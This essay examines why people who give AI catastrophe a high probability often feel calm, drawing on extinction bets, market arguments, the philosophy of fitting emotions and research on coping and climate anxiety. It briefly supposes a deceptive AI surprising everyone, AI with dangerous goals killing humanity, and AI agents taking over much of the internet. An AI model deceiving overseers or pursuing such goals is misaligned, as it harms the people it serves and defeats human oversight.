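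The same memoir describes an event in June 2023 where guests put notes on a chart showing when they expected AGI and how likely they thought it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest group expected AGI in around 20 years, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The second largest expected it in around 7 years, with a chance of about 75 percent. By the arithmetic in the table, £100 saved for later would be worth £75 to someone in the first group and £25 to someone in the second. If both kept saving at the same rate as their friends, only the second person's behaviour would be puzzling.

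### Betting on the end of the world

Ramsey thought we could measure belief by what a person would bet, but nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 up front in January 2017. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Under the terms Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth".

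Doubling in thirteen years means growing about 5.5 percent a year after inflation, so Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. For Yudkowsky it was an expensive loan that he might never have to repay. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2 percent above inflation, he should have accepted only if he thought the world had at least a 35 percent chance of ending by 2030.

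Yudkowsky is unlikely to have borrowed $100 for thirteen years because he needed the money, though, and he had another reason to bet. Caplan had won every public bet he had made, and according to the terms, Yudkowsky wanted to exploit this record to help save the world. The stake was small enough that he may have been joking.

Caplan's second bet is better evidence of his opponent's beliefs. He reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he paid Greg Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will owe him $500 plus inflation if the world survives until 2030. Since the bet lasts less than four years, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a rate at least 19 percent a year above inflation. Even if he could only borrow elsewhere at 10 percent above inflation, the deal would make financial sense only if he thought the world had about a 27 percent or greater chance of ending before 2030. Colbourn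 had also bet €10,000 on whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027, and the size of that bet suggests it was more than a gesture.

Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks anyone who took their pessimism seriously obviously would. This argument, too, is strong against a stated probability of 95 percent but weak against one of 30 percent. At 95 percent, a promise to repay £100 in ten years costs a borrower only £5 on average, so she should borrow as much as she can. At 30 percent, she has a 70 percent chance of having to repay it all. She may also think her last years would be better spent trying to prevent the disaster than on an expensive holiday.

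### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who expect an AI catastrophe should bet on a fall in the stock market. Many of those he asked about this said there was no way to bet on the apocalypse. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he replied that they could profit from signs of trouble before the catastrophe. If they say there won't be any signs because a deceptive AI would take everyone by surprise, they are predicting that nothing in the coming years will make investors share their fears. Cowen thinks this prediction suggests their argument is weak.

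He returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), where he proposed that people worried about AI should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out-of-the-money" puts, contracts that pay out if prices fall well below their present level. They could keep the rest of their savings in shares and, if they turned out to be wrong, think of the cost as insurance. Few of them do this, and Cowen suggests that "deep down" they realise AI won't be so bad.

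He was responding to the science journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. On this view, betting against the market would lose money if AI boosts the economy and be pointless if it kills everyone. The writer Matthew Yglesias makes a similar point in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). The investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy shares in companies such as Nvidia, which makes AI chips. They think AI will first transform the economy and may then kill us. In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air* (2026), Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom and puts his own p(doom) at 50 percent, says he expects AI to be the best thing that has ever happened to the economy until it stops listening to humans.

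Cowen doesn't accept profits from Nvidia as proof of sincerity, since someone who is wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares. That is fair, but the puts still aren't a good purchase for Shapira, because they would help him only if a crash came before the catastrophe and left him time to spend the money. Cowen's advice makes much more sense for people who expect smaller disasters first. Amodei, for example, fears that AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year, which would probably cause a crash that most people survived.

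Cowen's argument about persuasion also overlooks that investors can believe the warnings and still profit from holding shares. Suppose a new discovery convinced a fund manager that AI would probably kill everyone in 2035, after eight very profitable years. She could be terrified and still keep her shares, because selling them wouldn't save her. Prices could therefore stay high even as more investors accepted the warnings.

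Some of the smaller dangers already affect share prices. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that fears about AI hacking have helped to more than double the share price of CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, in six months. It also says that insurers struggle to cover AI because nobody has enough evidence to price its dangers.

Ordinary reluctance may explain much of the rest. Many people don't buy flood insurance either, and we don't usually infer that deep down they think the river is harmless. Buying puts every year is more complicated, and most of them would expire worthless.

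### Lying, repeating and believing

A person who calmly gives a 30 percent chance of AI catastrophe may be lying, may be repeating a number common in her group, or may believe it without feeling it. Her calm is consistent with all three, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

If people at AI companies were exaggerating the danger to sell their products, they should sound less worried in private than in public. Coxon's account of the executives and Sutskever's talk of a bunker suggest they sound more worried in private, but internal messages would be better evidence than testimony. The prospectuses that Anthropic and OpenAI will have to publish before they sell shares to the public might also be better evidence, because misleading investors can get a company into legal trouble. However, companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so a mention of extinction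 would not prove much.

A speaker can also be partly sincere. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings may be a marketing strategy, "at least in part". Someone who privately puts the probability at 5 percent might say 10 percent in an interview to get more attention. Véliz also suspects that many technology executives overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers would protect them. Such an executive could be calm because he expects to survive the catastrophe, even if he is quite sure it is coming.

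People who repeat their group's number may sincerely believe it because they trust the people they heard it from. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the big technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it. If so, their warnings are sincere, but hearing the same estimate from a hundred employees isn't much more informative than hearing it from one. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" is close to the median in the AI Impacts survey. He may have picked it up from his colleagues, or they may all have reached similar answers independently.

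One way to find out is to ask the researcher how she reached her number. Suppose she gives a 90 percent chance that AI powerful enough to kill everyone will exist within ten years, a 60 percent chance that such an AI would have dangerous goals, and a 20 percent chance that people would then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives about 11 percent, but she said 30. She might have left out another route to extinction, or made a mistake she is glad to correct. But if she can't explain the other 19 points and still insists on 30, she probably got the number from someone else.

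If her steps do lead to about 30 percent, and she says the same to her sister as to a journalist, she probably believes it, however well she sleeps, though she could still be wrong. *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all*, a post on the physician Vinay Prasad's website, grants that people who fear extinction from AI are sincere, and so are people who expect AI to cure cancer within five years. Its author has heard many sincere prophecies in medicine, including a promise that by 2015 doctors would choose blood pressure pills based on patients' genes.

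## Should fear match the size of the danger?

Someone can sincerely give extinction a 30 percent chance and still be making a mistake by not being afraid. We can ask whether fear would be fitting (meaning it would correctly represent AI as dangerous), whether it would be useful, and whether it is irrational not to feel it. People often answer one question with an argument about another. For example, "worrying won't help" is a reason to think fear is useless, but it doesn't show there is nothing to be afraid of.

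### What makes fear fitting

In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson separate the question of whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is right or useful to feel it. They compare the fit of an emotion to the truth of a belief. Fear of a bear is fitting if the bear is dangerous, whether or not the fear does anyone any good. *The good fit* (Yao, 2023) discusses two of their examples. A widower may have a moral reason not to grieve if his grief would harm his children, but that doesn't make his wife's death any less sad. And a racist joke may be funny even though it would be wrong to laugh at it. The fallacy is to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

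Arguments from usefulness can go wrong in the same way. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason imagines a demon who will torture you unless you admire something that isn't admirable. The threat would give you a strong reason to want to admire it, but wouldn't make it any more admirable. Likewise, even if fear made the researcher worse at her job, AI would be no less dangerous.

If her estimate is right, fear of AI is fitting, because AI, like thin ice, can be dangerous even if the worst never happens. But whether fear is fitting depends on the actual danger, not on her estimate. If she reasoned carefully from misleading evidence and the real risk is negligible, her fear is reasonable but unfitting.

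Mason adds that a fitting emotion has to be in proportion to its object. Someone who feels only slightly ashamed of something very shameful is underreacting. Mason leaves open whether the strength of a person's bodily feelings matters, but argues that attention and motivation do. In one example, Beatrice sees that she has done something gravely wrong but is barely moved to make amends, so her guilt is out of proportion. Fear motivates people to seek safety. If the researcher felt no urge to do anything about AI on the evening she wept, her fear may have been too weak despite her tears.

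Mason discusses episodes of emotion, meaning what someone feels at a particular time. On most nights the researcher feels no fear, so there is no episode to assess. A weak fear can be out of proportion, but it is less clear that feeling no fear is a mistake. Someone who is thinking about something else makes no mistake by not laughing at a funny joke.

### Permission or demand

In *Feeling Rational* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that an emotion is rational if it comes from true beliefs or from a reliable way of reaching them, contrary to the popular idea that rational people suppress their emotions. If he dreamed that his dead brother was alive, learning the truth on waking would end his happiness, but no truth would end the sadness that followed. He thinks calm needs justifying too, because it is also an emotional state that can be mistaken. Someone who stays calm as hot iron approaches their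 face, because they believe it is cool, is making a mistake, just as they would be if they feared cool iron because they believed it was hot.

In both cases, the feeling is wrong because the belief is false. The researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the iron is hot, and she may be right, but she is calm. Under Yudkowsky's rule, her calm is wrong only if it comes from a mistake, such as a vague assumption that nothing so terrible could happen. He seems to allow for people like her in another example, in which a goblin lives in your closet and ties your shoelaces together. Most people would be angry, but a very even-tempered person might not be, even though she would still expect to find her laces tied.

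In a discussion of *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a reply to the essay, one reader takes Yudkowsky to mean that any emotion is rational if rational beliefs directly cause it. On this reading, he permits fear but doesn't require it. Another reader points out that the same belief can produce different feelings. If the brother were a serial killer who had escaped from custody, the news that he was alive might not bring much joy. Feelings also depend on what people care about, so a lack of fear could mean that the researcher doesn't much mind whether humanity survives, though her pay cut suggests that she does.

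Yudkowsky's later writing also suggests that he doesn't demand fear. In the essay about his own calm, he recalls someone who expected to build AGI long before it was feasible. After meeting Yudkowsky, this person began agonising over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thinks they had come nowhere near success, but he says the agonising would have been a mistake even if the world had nearly ended, because the story of that near miss would still not have been about one person's guilt.

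The philosopher Hans Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), claiming that people ought to be afraid. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* accepts such claims if they mean that people should deliberately try to imagine the danger. That is a more reasonable demand, because a researcher can choose to spend an hour picturing what she predicts, even though she can't choose to be frightened. If she has honestly tried and is still calm, she has done what Jonas could fairly ask. The article also points out that people tell others what they ought to feel in order to press them to feel as their group does, which is a reason to be wary of such claims in a field where many people are anxious.

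### Courage without fear

D'Arms and Jacobson think that being unafraid can be better than feeling a fitting fear. They imagine a brave warrior in a battle that must not be lost. His situation merits fear, but fear wouldn't help him fight, so they think the ideal warrior doesn't feel it. According to a review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they still hold that virtuous people will not fear everything that merits fear.

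Yao replies that for Aristotle, feeling accurately is part of being virtuous. His brave man is less afraid of dying in a crucial battle because he sees, correctly by Aristotle's standards, that such a death would be noble, though losing his life still pains him. On this view, a lack of fear is harder to justify in the researcher's case. Her work may be noble, but dying along with everyone else because a machine had the wrong goals is not, so nothing about extinction itself makes it less fearsome.

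Yao also thinks that a person's character can be evidence about whether her emotions fit. She takes an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a woman despises her daughter-in-law, then remembers her own snobbery and jealousy and reconsiders her. Similarly, if the researcher has always assumed that things will work out, and was just as calm before a business failed or a parent died, she has reason to suspect that her calm about AI is complacent.

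Paytas (2021), in *Be Not Afraid*, goes further than D'Arms and Jacobson and ranks fearlessness above courage. Paytas distinguishes being afraid of a danger from wanting to avoid it. Suppose the former boxing champion Lennox Lewis leaves a pub because a larger, younger man wants to fight him. Lewis isn't afraid if he leaves only because he sees nothing to gain, and would fight without hesitation if he thought it right. Paytas holds that if he were afraid, he would still feel an urge to avoid the fight, at least for a while, after deciding to face it.

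In this sense, the researcher can want very much to avoid extinction, and work hard to prevent it, without being afraid. The comparison isn't perfect, because she can't leave the planet the way Lewis can leave the pub. But it shows that someone can respond strongly to a danger without fear, so her lack of fear doesn't show that her response is weak.

### The grim-o-meter

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the danger from AI, thinks people should stop trying to match their mood to the state of the world. In "Detach the Grim-o-Meter", he describes an internal gauge that many people try to keep accurate. They get a little grimmer when they hear about an earthquake, and may feel guilty if they can't stay grim for long enough. His argument goes roughly like this:

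1. A person's mood has only a few settings, perhaps seven, or twelve on a good day.
2. The state of the world varies far more than that, because it includes billions of lives and everything humanity might become.
3. A gauge that tracked the world would therefore stay at its grimmest until humanity was safe. If people reset it to suit the range of events in their own lifetimes, it would swing about in response to news that hardly affects their daily lives.
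4. The point of grimness is to help people buckle down when the work in front of them gets harder, and neither gauge would do that.

He concludes that people should let their mood follow the task at hand and relax when they can. Someone can look at the worst things in the world, feel a cold resolve to change them, and then enjoy a picnic.

A mood would track the world badly if it rose in proportion to the expected number of deaths. Suppose it has twelve settings, and the top one stands for the death of all eight billion people. Each setting then covers about 670 million deaths. The researcher's 30 percent amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, which would put her at about the fourth setting. But a war that killed 50 million people would hardly affect her mood, and her sister's death wouldn't affect it at all.

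We could instead let the lowest setting stand for one death and each later setting for eight times as many as the one before, so that the twelfth stands for about 8.6 billion. Her sister's death would now register. But the researcher would have to spend ten years at the eleventh setting, and she would have been at that same setting even if her estimate had been 10 percent.

Soares makes a good case that constant grimness would be a bad way to live, because it would be neither useful nor pleasant. But it could still be fitting if the world were bad enough. Using his argument to conclude that it is unfitting would repeat the mistake D'Arms and Jacobson described, with usefulness in place of morality. Grimness is also a mood that colours everything, whereas fear is about something in particular, so the researcher could fittingly fear AI for five minutes and still enjoy the picnic.

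The argument better supports the claim that a lack of fear isn't irrational. If nobody can keep their feelings in proportion to the state of the world, it is hard to call one person irrational for failing to. This excuse is weaker for someone who could easily feel some fear but deliberately avoids it.

Evolutionary psychology gives Soares's fourth step some support. *Fear and Fitness* (Marks and Nesse, 1994) compares each emotion to a computer program for a specific task, such as fear for escaping an attacking tiger. The researcher has nothing to run from tonight, so fear may be of little use to her. But if her mood depends only on the task at hand, she can't use it to judge whether that task is the right one. If she gets grim only when her code fails, she needs some other way to notice that the danger has grown, such as keeping her estimate up to date.

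### When the number and the feeling disagree

Soares's advice assumes that people can judge the state of the world without help from their feelings. Carlsmith once thought that his lack of visceral worry might be a sign that the argument about AI was wrong. He still thinks that some people who urge others to ignore their guts are trying, knowingly or not, to get past an important defence. For example, someone who can't refute a salesman's pitch but feels uneasy about him may be wise not to buy.

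Carlsmith came to trust his gut less on AI partly because of how people react to other things they know are coming. Young men leaving for war among flags and smiling relatives may agree that the trenches will be horrible and that they will probably see friends die, but they don't expect it at a gut level. People also find it hard to believe that they will die, and Carlsmith doesn't think this is much evidence that they won't. He quotes Katja Grace's remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935, when it hadn't happened yet. He also doubted his gut because language models surprised him, even though he had expected their progress.

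A lack of fear is evidence against a danger only if fear would have been more likely had the danger been real. Consider an experienced firefighter who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a floor is about to collapse. Suppose she gets a bad feeling about nine in ten floors that are about to collapse, and about only one in ten that are sound. If she feels nothing this time, she should lower her estimate to

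(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 percent. The AI researcher has never lived through an extinction, so her gut has had no such training. Suppose she would be calm on 95 evenings in 100 if the danger were real and on 98 if it weren't. By the same calculation, a calm evening should lower her estimate from 30 percent to about 29. Further calm evenings would add little, because they probably all have the same cause.

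Her feeling that the argument is too strange to be true may come more from her experience with arguments than from what she knows about AI. She may have heard many clever arguments for startling conclusions, most of which turned out to be wrong. How much weight that experience deserves depends on how similar those arguments were to this one, and whether she had already allowed for them when she settled on 30 percent.

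*Generalized Hangriness* (2025), a LessWrong post, treats emotions as claims that can be true or false, and argues that false ones can still be informative about something else. The title comes from "hangry", meaning irritable from hunger. A hungry man's anger at his colleague may be better evidence that he needs lunch than that the colleague is annoying. Similarly, the researcher's calm may show that she is well fed and her street is quiet, while being very weak evidence about AI.

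Strong fear needs as much scrutiny as calm. Carlsmith uses the phobia of flying to show that being close to something can mislead people, but he still tends to trust his future self about AI, whether that self is more frightened or less. If he meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he will suspect that he was missing something before, not that he has become biased.

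That is even-handed, but people also become calm just by getting used to things, so being close to a danger doesn't guarantee a better judgement of it. It is more useful to ask whether the person would have reacted the same way without the danger. The nervous passenger would be just as frightened on a perfectly safe plane, so her fear isn't evidence about the safety of this one. The researcher could ask whether she would have wept at an equally impressive model she knew was harmless. If so, perhaps because it made her own skills seem worthless, her tears were no reason to raise her estimate.

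### What would be inconsistent

The researcher isn't inconsistent just because she says 30 percent and feels calm. Her estimate implies that fear would be fitting, but not that she must always feel it. *Conviction without self-deception* makes a similar point about a swimmer who feels certain of victory before a race and advises people to "stop conflating feelings with beliefs". The swimmer's conviction is a feeling, so it doesn't contradict an honest forecast that she will probably lose.

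She would be inconsistent if her calm depended on a belief that contradicts her estimate, for example if she fell asleep easily because she was sure, at bedtime, that somebody would solve the problem in time. She would also be inconsistent if she thought her calm was strong evidence that AI is safe but left her estimate at 30 percent, or if she believed that anyone who accepts such an estimate ought to be terrified but made an exception for herself. If her estimate rose on the evening she wept and fell again by the weekend, with no new evidence either time, the incoherence would be in her estimates rather than in the gap between them and her feelings.

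She could also fall short without contradicting herself. Suppose a colleague suggests an easy precaution that would clearly lower the risk. She agrees that it is worth taking but feels no inclination to take it. Like Beatrice's guilt, her response would be too weak for what she thinks is at stake. If she took the precaution that afternoon, even calmly, this criticism would no longer apply.

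## What emotional distance protects and what it costs

Even if the researcher's calm doesn't contradict her estimate, she might be better off without it. But a student who replied to Carlsmith in 2023 thought that coming to feel what he already believed about AI had done him more harm than good. The change came about six months before he wrote *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, around the time he also realised on a gut level that he would die one day, probably well before he wanted to.

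He became depressed and lost much of his motivation to work. He cared less about helping others and more about protecting himself. He deferred his exams, expected a lower degree mark, and says he failed to run his university's effective altruism group well. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) He also found that he thought less clearly and was much worse at judging which causes mattered most.

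The experience also led the student to examine his beliefs about AI much more closely, and he thinks his opinions about AI safety are somewhat better as a result. He considers this gain small, and says in one comment that feeling his beliefs has made him worse overall at forming true ones. Carlsmith answered that his essay was about accuracy, and that how to handle gut feelings in practice is a separate question. The two were hard to separate in the student's case because depression can affect reasoning. It can also make people judge their own reasoning too harshly, so the deferred exams are stronger evidence of harm than his impression that he was thinking badly.

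The student gives several reasons why others might fare better. He has a history of ruminative obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people go over the same distressing thoughts again and again, and he advises almost everyone with the condition not to try what he did. He was also having other difficulties at the time. And he had little to gain, because he had always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel. Someone who can't act on a danger until she feels it might gain a lot more.

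He also came to feel two things at once, that AI might kill everyone and that he himself would die. So did a man who commented on *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a 2025 essay about living with a very high p(doom). At 35, after an illness and some news about AI, he felt for the first time that he was mortal and that the world was in danger. Until then he had felt like a permanent observer watching a livestream of his life. He had panic attacks for months, which he links to his own mortality. Neither man's story shows how much he would have suffered if he had felt only the danger from AI.

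### Avoidance in the short and long run

Psychologists have studied distance mostly in people with more ordinary troubles. In 1985 Suls and Fletcher combined studies that compared avoiding a source of stress, for example by distracting oneself, with paying attention to it. Neither was better overall, but avoidance tended to work better at first and attention worked better later. Even in the short run, attention could work better if people focused on physical sensations rather than their emotions.

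Levine and colleagues (1987) found a similar pattern in a small study of men hospitalized with heart disease. Those who were most in denial about their illness spent fewer days in intensive care and showed fewer signs of heart trouble there. But in the year after they went home, they followed medical advice less closely and spent more days back in hospital.

Newer research on people who have been through something terrible mostly agrees that avoidance doesn't help in the long run. *Evaluation of Multidimensional Functional Impairment in Adult Sexual Assault Survivors*, a 2023 review, concludes that avoidance may help at first because it keeps a survivor from reliving the assault, but isn't a solution in the medium or long term. A survivor assaulted on her way to work, for example, may have to keep avoiding that street. *Avoidant and Approach-Oriented Coping Strategies, Meaning Making, and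 Mental Health Among Adults* (2025) followed people who had lost someone to suicide or a drug overdose. Those who relied more on avoidance had more symptoms of prolonged grief and traumatic stress about six months later, though not significantly more depression.

These effects were small. People whose avoidance was one standard deviation above average had symptoms about 0.14 standard deviations above average, and avoidance accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in symptoms. *Lower Avoidant Coping Mediates the Relationship of Emotional Intelligence With Well-Being* (2022) describes two meta-analyses that linked avoidance to lower well-being. One found a small association and the other a moderate one.

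It is also hard to tell what causes what. *The association of coping to physical and psychological health outcomes* (2002) reports that adults who distanced themselves from their problems, avoided them or indulged in wishful thinking tended to have worse health, but so did those who sought support from other people. Seeking support is unlikely to make people ill, so people in more trouble probably look for more support, and they may also have more to avoid. Aldwin and Revenson, in *Does coping help?*, surveyed 291 adults over time and found that poor mental health led people to use strategies such as escapism, and that the ways they coped then affected their mental health.

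Some questionnaires count very different ways of coping as avoidance. *Exploring the Role of Coping Strategies on the Impact of Client Suicide*, a study of therapists who had lost a client to suicide, found that those who scored high on avoidance suffered more in both the short and the long term. Its avoidance scale included self-blame and substance use as well as distraction.

The heart patients are the most useful comparison for the researcher because they suggest how denial can do harm in the long run. After they went home, the men most in denial followed medical advice less. For *Different types of denial account for short and long term recovery*, Bar-On interviewed 89 men after a first heart attack and distinguished denying that the illness concerned them, denying that they were vulnerable, and denying that they had any responsibility. A man who sleeps well but takes his tablets is very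 different from one who thinks he has no part in his own recovery. The researcher's pay cut suggests that she is more like the first.

Distance can also affect how people treat others. *Potentially traumatic events, coping strategies and associations with mental health* describes young people living through armed conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Girls who tried to forget or distract themselves had fewer psychological and behavioural problems, but also less empathy. Boys showed no difference on any of these measures. The research suggests that forgetting may help when people can do very little about the danger, as these girls could not end a war. But the lower empathy is a reason for caution, because a calm researcher might be less help to a frightened colleague than she realises.

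### Hiding a feeling

A person can hide her fear without being emotionally distant from it. Gross and Levenson (1997) showed sad, neutral and amusing films to 180 female students and asked half of them not to let their feelings show. Hiding sadness didn't make them feel less sad, but it increased the nervous system's activation of the heart and blood vessels. Hiding amusement did make them feel less amused.

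If the same is true of fear, hiding it strains the executives who, according to Coxon, sound sensible in public and frightened in private, and it brings them no relief. The researcher's case may be different, since she seems to have little fear to hide. The experiment also can't show what happens to people who hide their fear for years, since a film lasts only a few minutes.

In 2013 Bonanno and Burton argued that psychologists had been too quick to call some ways of coping healthy and others unhealthy. They thought it matters more whether a person notices what a situation requires, has several ways of responding, and changes course when one isn't working. An earlier study by Bonanno and colleagues, of students who started college in New York around the time of the September 11 attacks, supports part of this. Students who were better at both showing and hiding emotion when asked to were less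 distressed by the end of their second year, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial distress.

On this view, the researcher's sound sleep is weak evidence that she copes well. Better evidence would be that she can let the danger affect her when she needs to, for example when she has to explain it to her sister or decide whether a project is still worth doing.

### Worry and action on climate change

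People who distance themselves emotionally from a danger may also do less about it. Climate change is the best place to look for evidence because it threatens everyone and researchers have surveyed many people about it. Bouman and colleagues (2020) analysed survey answers from more than 44,000 people in 23 countries. Those who worried more about climate change tended to feel more personal responsibility for it, and were more likely to save energy and support climate policies.

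But worry often comes with distress. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. Climate anxiety was associated with poorer mental well-being in 31 of the countries, with environmentally friendly behaviour in 24, and with activism in only 12. In 2025 Kühner and colleagues combined 94 studies and also found that people with more climate anxiety reported lower well-being but did more about the climate.

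None of this establishes that worry causes action, since someone who joins a campaign will hear more bad news and may worry more as a result. Acting with others may also make worry easier to bear. In a 2022 survey of 284 American students by Schwartz and colleagues, those whose thoughts about the climate disturbed their sleep or concentration tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning, but not among those who took private measures, such as recycling.

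Climate scientists know more about the danger than most activists do, and many of them are distressed by it. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed the 233 living scientists who had written a major report for the United Nations' climate panel. Of the 92 who replied, about six in ten expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, and a similar share said that concern about climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. Distressed scientists may have been more likely to reply, but they were evidently still able to write the report, just as the Australian scientists who spoke of suppressing painful feelings carried on with their research.

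The student who answered Carlsmith doesn't fit the usual pattern, because he became more frightened and did less. These surveys describe averages, and mild or moderate worry may motivate people while severe distress leaves them unable to work. People worried about the climate also have simpler ways to act than a student worried about AI. They can insulate their houses, for example, and will be warmer even if nobody else does the same.

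### Confronting doom slowly

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* recommends very little emotional distance. Its author, who posts on LessWrong as Ruby, compares his situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that he and everyone else he cares about have it too. He argues that someone who believes in the danger but never thinks about it is hardly better off than someone who doesn't believe in it.

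Ruby therefore tries to let himself feel grief or dread without fighting it. He draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings while they pursue what they value. He says he accepts the feelings but still wants to change the situation. He thinks people can tolerate nearly every emotion, and that they can be sad about the world while enjoying a good meal. The dread often becomes less noticeable when he stops struggling with it.

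This approach is meant to protect the accuracy of his beliefs. He won't make himself feel better by adopting a more comforting view of the danger or by filling his days with distractions. But he notices that painful feelings can distort an estimate. Depression makes all his predictions gloomier, and uncertainty is so unpleasant that he feels tempted to raise his p(doom) just to settle the matter. He also suspects that bad news hurts less if he has no hope left.

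The approach may fail for people who are prone to obsession. Ruby warns that anyone who can think of nothing else probably also has a mental health problem, even if the fear is justified. Ruby recommends a therapy in which people face a distressing thought without performing their usual rituals. A commenter thought the essay sounded obsessive, as if its author kept rewording the same prediction of doom in the hope of finally feeling differently about it. As an exercise, the commenter suggested spending a few minutes in private making the best possible case that p(doom) is close to zero.

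The worry about obsession has some support. *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology*, a 2010 meta-analysis of 114 studies, found that rumination, or repeatedly dwelling on distress, had a stronger link to psychological disorders than avoidance or suppression did. Acceptance had a weaker link to better mental health than its wide use in therapy would suggest. How often people say they accept their feelings is a poor measure of what a course of therapy can do, so this result doesn't mean that therapies based on acceptance fail. But someone guided only by an essay has no therapist to tell them when acceptance has turned into rumination.

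Ruby puts the chance of doom at 90 to 95 percent, and the comparison with a terminal illness makes sense at that level. The researcher, who puts it at 30 percent, is more like a patient who will probably recover. If she grieved as though everyone she loved were certain to die, her grief would not match her own estimate.

### "We will win"

Hutchinson (2026), in *Feelings about the end of the world*, describes how several of her friends live with the danger from AI. One thinks very powerful AI will come soon and is quite likely to end in disaster, but she stays calm and keeps working by deliberately remaining in the frame of "we will win".

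Emotional distance probably protects motivation. Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people can't work hard on a plan if, at a gut level, they give it less than a 70 percent chance of success. If that is right, a person who puts the chance at 5 percent needs either an unusual temperament or a way to avoid feeling those odds while working.

Unlike a swimmer who feels certain of victory in the middle of a race, someone working on AI safety often has to decide whether to abandon a project, and thinking "we will win" may make a failing one look better than it is. Ruby lists pretending that one's own plan will work as one of the distortions he thinks undermine good planning. The frame is therefore riskier for the head of a team, who has to choose between plans, than for an engineer who has agreed to finish one. It would also do little for someone like Ruby, who can't comfort himself with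 a thought he considers false.

He prefers another solution, which he takes from Yudkowsky. People who think survival is unlikely can aim for a more achievable goal, such as slightly raising the chance of survival, and expect to succeed without deceiving themselves. But a person may find it hard to stay motivated when success means only a slightly smaller chance that her children will die.

Hutchinson's account of her friend is only one sentence long, and it doesn't mention how the frame holds up after bad news.

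### A fast world and a slow one

Ruby's collection of other people's advice, *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), quotes an essay by the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who says she lives in two worlds. In the fast one, AI will transform everything within a few years. In the slow one, she has all the time she ever had, and it doesn't matter if she wastes a day. She can stay in the fast world for minutes or hours, but then her mind snaps back, as if she were pulling her hand out of ice water. She also discusses the two worlds in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI Timelines and Human Psychology*.

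Hastings-Woodhouse calls living in the slow world a form of denial and compartmentalization, but still recommends it. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk should work in the fast world but not live in it. This would protect their evenings and friendships, and perhaps their ability to keep working for years.

A study described by The Psychologist suggests that putting problems out of mind is different from escaping into fantasies about them. The researchers measured the two habits separately and found that conflict between work and family lowered satisfaction only among people given to fantasies. But they also measured detachment from work directly, and it made almost no difference, so the study gives only limited support to leaving work at the office.

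In the slow world, people can overlook questions that concern both worlds. Whether to have a child, or how long to put off visiting an ageing parent, depends partly on how long a person thinks the world will last. Ruby wants people to settle such questions in the fast world. He doesn't object to someone putting the dread aside for an afternoon, but he thinks constantly trying to avoid it is a bad sign. By that test, the researcher's dinners are harmless as long as she sometimes thinks about the danger when she doesn't have to.

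This approach works less well for people whose fear is about their home life. Hutchinson mostly fears that her son might not live to grow up, and that is hard to stop thinking about when she leaves work. She worries that she would break if she looked too hard at the future she expects. She still wants to understand the risks in concrete terms, but she doesn't think she has a duty to feel sad about them. She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments to avoid going blind.

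Her image fits the researcher's position quite well. The student reached a similar conclusion and has decided not to think about animal suffering at a gut level either. But the method depends on people reading their instruments. If the researcher never reconsiders her 30 percent because it causes her no discomfort, she won't notice when it is out of date.

### A study nobody has done

Nobody appears to have tracked both the moods and the stated probabilities of a group of AI researchers over time. Hutchinson's friends and Ivanov's therapy clients are useful examples, but they can't show which way of coping works best.

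In an online discussion about whether fear was distorting people's views on AI, one participant proposed measuring how bad people feel. He suggested the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a standard questionnaire in which people rate how strongly they feel each of twenty emotions, such as "scared" and "enthusiastic". Researchers could test whether people feel worse after becoming convinced that AI is dangerous, and better if they change their minds. He also wanted to know whether people who take up something like exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in the danger. The writer he was answering liked the idea but said that he himself was poorly suited to carry it out.

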